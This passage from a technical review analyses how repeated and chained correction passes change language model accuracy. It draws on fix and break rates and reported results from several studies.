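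| Passes | Small model, constant rates | Small model, errors tracked | Larger model, constant rates | Larger model, errors tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 74.8% | 82.3% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 81.0% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 75.8% | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| Limit | 87.2% | 66.7% | 78.3% | 66.7% |

The small model's accuracy now peaks after three passes and then declines. Eventually almost all the remaining errors are logic errors, for which the break-even accuracy is 66.7%. A real corrector might do better, because the break rate can fall too. If the corrector leaves a correct draft unchanged on one pass, it may reliably do so on later passes.

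With greedy decoding, a corrector always picks the most likely next token, so the same input always gives the same output. If it returns a wrong draft unchanged, every later pass will do the same.

The three models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* retried only their wrong answers, so their results allow a rough check of whether fix rates stay constant over repeated attempts. If each model had kept its single-attempt fix rate, GPT-3.5 would have fixed 61% of its errors in three rounds, Claude 64% and DeepSeek 42%. They fixed 68%, 61% and 20%. The assumption roughly holds for GPT-3.5 and Claude, the two weaker models, but fails for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek had few errors to fix.

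### Repeating the arithmetic corrector

The clearest results for a separate corrector come from Welleck and colleagues. On Multitask, accuracy was 73.53% after one pass over all of GPT-Neo's drafts and 74.31% after five passes, a gain of about four problems out of 510.

If the first pass's fix and break rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have reached 81.6% after two passes and 85.5% after five. When an oracle let the corrector revise only wrong programs, accuracy was 78.24% after one pass and 79.80% after five. The first pass left about 111 wrong programs, and four more passes fixed only about eight of them. Greedy decoding probably explains much of this small gain, because the corrector had no new information or randomness to lead it to a different answer.

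Adding feedback helped much more than adding passes. Welleck and colleagues trained a version of the corrector that also reads a comment on the current program, such as a note that 3 should be subtracted. GPT-3 Instruct wrote the comments. With these comments, five passes over all the drafts reached 81.76% accuracy. However, GPT-3 Instruct was given the correct solution, so its comments may have revealed part of the answer. The comment for a correct program was just "Correct", a signal to leave the program unchanged. This probably explains why using an oracle to protect correct programs raised accuracy only slightly, to 82.35%.

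Detoxification, an easier task, benefited more from repetition. Toxicity fell over up to three passes, and here the corrector sampled its output at random.

Training the corrector partly on its own outputs, a step that Welleck and colleagues call exploration, should help prepare it for a second pass. Removing this step lowered accuracy on all three sets of problems:

| Problems | Without exploration | With exploration |
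|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (simple word problems) | 89.20% | 99.17% |
| Multitask | 73.49% | 78.24% |
| GSM8K | 17.60% | 23.96% |

These scores correspond to a single pass over wrong drafts, so exploration helped even on text the corrector hadn't written. Exploration also supplies extra correct programs to use as targets, which may account for some of the gain. The comparison doesn't measure how much exploration helps a second pass.

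### Repeated revision in newer models

The 2026 evidence on repeated revision comes from models that revise their own work, and most of it shows small or irregular gains after the first round. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tests up to three rounds of self-correction with two sizes of Qwen3 on six benchmarks. The first round produced most of the improvement. When the system kept a new answer only if its quality score rose, further rounds didn't help and sometimes made results slightly worse. When the system always kept the new answer, the 4-billion-parameter model continued to improve, while the 8-billion-parameter model peaked in the second round.

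Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had a model write several solutions, criticise and revise each one for a set number of rounds, and then take the most common answer. With eight solutions per problem, accuracy on a set of competition problems changed as follows:

| Rounds of revision | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 35.0% |
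| 4 | 32.5% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 40.0% |

Scores do not rise steadily with repeated correction, but the test is small. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 problems, so two more correct answers would add five points.

Later rounds can also break what already worked. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), coding agents attempt long programming tasks three times, with feedback between attempts. The agents kept meeting more of the new requirements, though the gains shrank. But between the second and third attempts, the pass rate on tests that the original code already passed fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 85% to 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex. All these figures are multiples of five, so each change could come from a single task.

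### Chaining different correctors

A second corrector can fix errors that the first one can't, such as layout errors that remain after the first has corrected the arithmetic. The second corrector's upstream model is the whole system before it, including the first corrector. The second corrector helps only if the accuracy of that system is below the second corrector's break-even accuracy, so a corrector that works well alone may lower accuracy at the end of a chain.

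Order matters as well. Let the correctors have fix rates f₁ and f₂ and break rates b₁ and b₂, and suppose these don't depend on which runs first. Applying the one-pass formula twice in each order and subtracting gives

(accuracy with 1 then 2) − (accuracy with 2 then 1) = f₂b₁ − f₁b₂

The difference in final accuracy between the two orders doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. The corrector with the higher ratio of fixes to breaks, f/b, should go last, because nothing afterwards can undo its work. If one corrector has a fix rate of 34% and the other 18%, and both have a break rate of 5%, the better order gains 0.8 points. This assumes that each corrector's rates are the same in either order, which is doubtful for correctors with different specialities. A corrector that rewrites whole sentences may spoil a layout that another has just repaired, which is a good reason to correct layout last.

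No one appears to have published a swap test with a chain of trained correctors. The closest experiment, by Reitich, used three models that had not been trained as correctors. Mistral revised its answer with Llama's solution in its prompt, as in Reitich's other tests, and then Qwen 2.5 checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Reitich measured the fix and break rates of each step separately and tested whether combining them predicted the result of the whole chain.

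This works if Qwen treats all right answers alike and all wrong answers alike, however Mistral reached them. This assumption held fairly well on average, but not for every kind of problem. When Reitich used overall rates from two sets of problems to predict accuracy on a third, the prediction was 12.1 points too high for pairs of linear equations and 10.7 points too high for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Separate rates for each kind of problem cut these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points.

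Mixing models in a chain needn't cause a penalty. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked models to write texts that had an exact length and contained certain words. A program reported every remaining fault, and the model had up to eight revisions. On 240 of these tasks, the experimenters also gave some models each other's first drafts:

| Reviser | Success on its own drafts | Success on other models' drafts |
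|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 81.2% to 85.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| GLM-4 9B | 8.3% | 12.9% |

All four models did better when revising drafts they hadn't written. Changing the writer of the draft moved Llama's score by at most 9 points, while replacing Llama with another reviser on the same drafts lowered success by 42 to 77 points. Some drafts may have been easier to fix than others. These were prompted models on a task with perfect feedback, so a corrector trained on one model's drafts could be more sensitive to a change of writer.

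### Correcting sentence by sentence

In *Stream Aligner*, the upstream model writes one sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected text. If the corrector fixes an early step in a calculation, the upstream model can do the rest, so the corrector can be less capable. But transfer has to work in both directions, because the upstream model must also continue from sentences it didn't write.

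The training drafts came from Alpaca-7B and several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, including all the upstream models in the main tests. The results therefore show how the method works on different familiar models, not whether it transfers to a new one. With a 2-billion-parameter corrector behind Llama2-70B-Chat, GPT-4 compared the corrected answers with Llama's own. The net win rates varied greatly with the number of rounds, each of which corrects one sentence:

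| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | −29.2% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 62.7% | −13.0% |
| 7 | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 22.2% |

The gains in the paper's abstract, 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, both come from round 7. Harmlessness was highest in that round, but helpfulness had already fallen by almost half, which the paper attributes to overly wordy answers. The paper also calls the evaluation unstable, which fits the jump in harmlessness from −12.0% in round 6 to 36.0% in round 7. For comparison, the original Aligner scored 21.3% for helpfulness and 7.2% for harmlessness.

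In mathematics, accuracy mostly rose with each round. A 2-billion-parameter corrector improved Llama3-8B by 6.1 points, and an 8-billion one by 11.3. An 8-billion corrector improved the stronger Llama3-70B by only 3.5 points. A 70-billion corrector did little better, improving it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds and 4.1 after 20. The problems came from the three easiest of the five levels in MATH, so Llama3-70B probably left few errors to correct.

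On the same task, the 2-billion-parameter sentence-level corrector did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Aligner that revised whole answers. This supports the idea that a strong upstream model can make good use of small repairs. The evidence is weaker for models from other families, which may be less likely to continue in line with a corrected sentence.

### Retraining the upstream model on corrected text

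Corrected answers can also be used to train the upstream model. Ji and colleagues paired each answer from Alpaca2-7B with its correction and trained the model to prefer the corrected version, using either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. They repeated this for three rounds, each time training a new corrector on a new batch of human preference data.

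The purpose was to keep the training pairs close to what the upstream model currently writes. In ordinary repeated training, the model changes while the pairs still reflect its older answers, so the reward model may misjudge the new ones. According to Ji and colleagues' plot, ordinary training on the three batches made Alpaca2-7B more helpful but left its answers unsafe, while training on corrected answers made it both more helpful and safer.

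Each round of retraining also replaces the upstream model. The new model's answers should be closer to the corrector's output and contain fewer of the errors that the corrector can fix. Ji and colleagues trained a new corrector each round, so their results don't show how quickly an old one stops being useful.

Retraining can also teach the upstream model to make the kinds of errors that the corrector always misses, because those errors enter the training data in approved answers. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) studies a similar problem in simulated systems where a verifier checks answers. The initial error rate was 43.7%, of which the verifier could detect only 10.3 percentage points. Repeated correction lowered the error rate to 24.9%, because learning from detectable errors also removed some undetectable ones. When the system trained on answers that the verifier had wrongly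 accepted, the error rate after eight rounds was 29.6%. The simulations assume that the verifier's blind spots stay the same, which the paper calls its least realistic assumption.

### When to stop

If a program can check whether a text meets the goal, the corrector can stop once it does. Welleck and colleagues did this, with a limit of three passes, on tasks that require a text to include certain words or facts. The share of requirements met rose from 91.4% to 94.6% for everyday sentences and from 91.5% to 98.8% for restaurant descriptions.

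Without such a check, an unchanged answer is the simplest signal. Under greedy decoding, it guarantees that another pass of the same corrector will change nothing. Under random sampling, it is still informative. Jiang and colleagues found that 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, repeated an earlier text exactly. Among texts still wrong after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after adjusting for distance from the target.

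Showing the reviser less of the conversation can break such a loop without solving the problem. When a model repeated a text, Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier drafts and feedback. Llama 3.1 8B then produced something new 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points. GLM-4 produced something new 49 points more often, and its success rate rose by 5 points. A corrector that reads only the prompt and the latest draft never sees earlier drafts or feedback, so it may escape some loops but can also return to a mistake it made two passes earlier.

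A judge that estimates the probability that an answer is right can decide on every pass whether to revise it. The threshold is f/(f + b), using the rates for that pass. For the small model in the invented example, with errors tracked by kind, the threshold falls from 87.2% on the first pass to 84.0%, 79.6% and 75.0% on the next three. By the fourth pass the model's accuracy is 76.0%, which is above the threshold, so revising every answer again would lower accuracy.

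Even a single revision pass can lower accuracy. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, compared several ways of prompting models to revise their own answers once. DeepSeek-R1 initially solved 84.7% of puzzles that require an expression equal to 24. It solved 52.0% after criticising and revising its answers with a common method called Self-Refine, but 85.7% when it first restated the task as a general template. The right number of passes therefore depends on the revision method as well as the model.

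The number of passes chosen for one upstream model may be wrong for another. In the invented example, three passes are best for the small model and raise its accuracy by 16 points, but they lower the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points. After a swap, someone needs to score a labelled sample of the new model's answers before any correction and after each pass. The gain at the chosen stopping point should then be measured on a second sample, because the best of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate.
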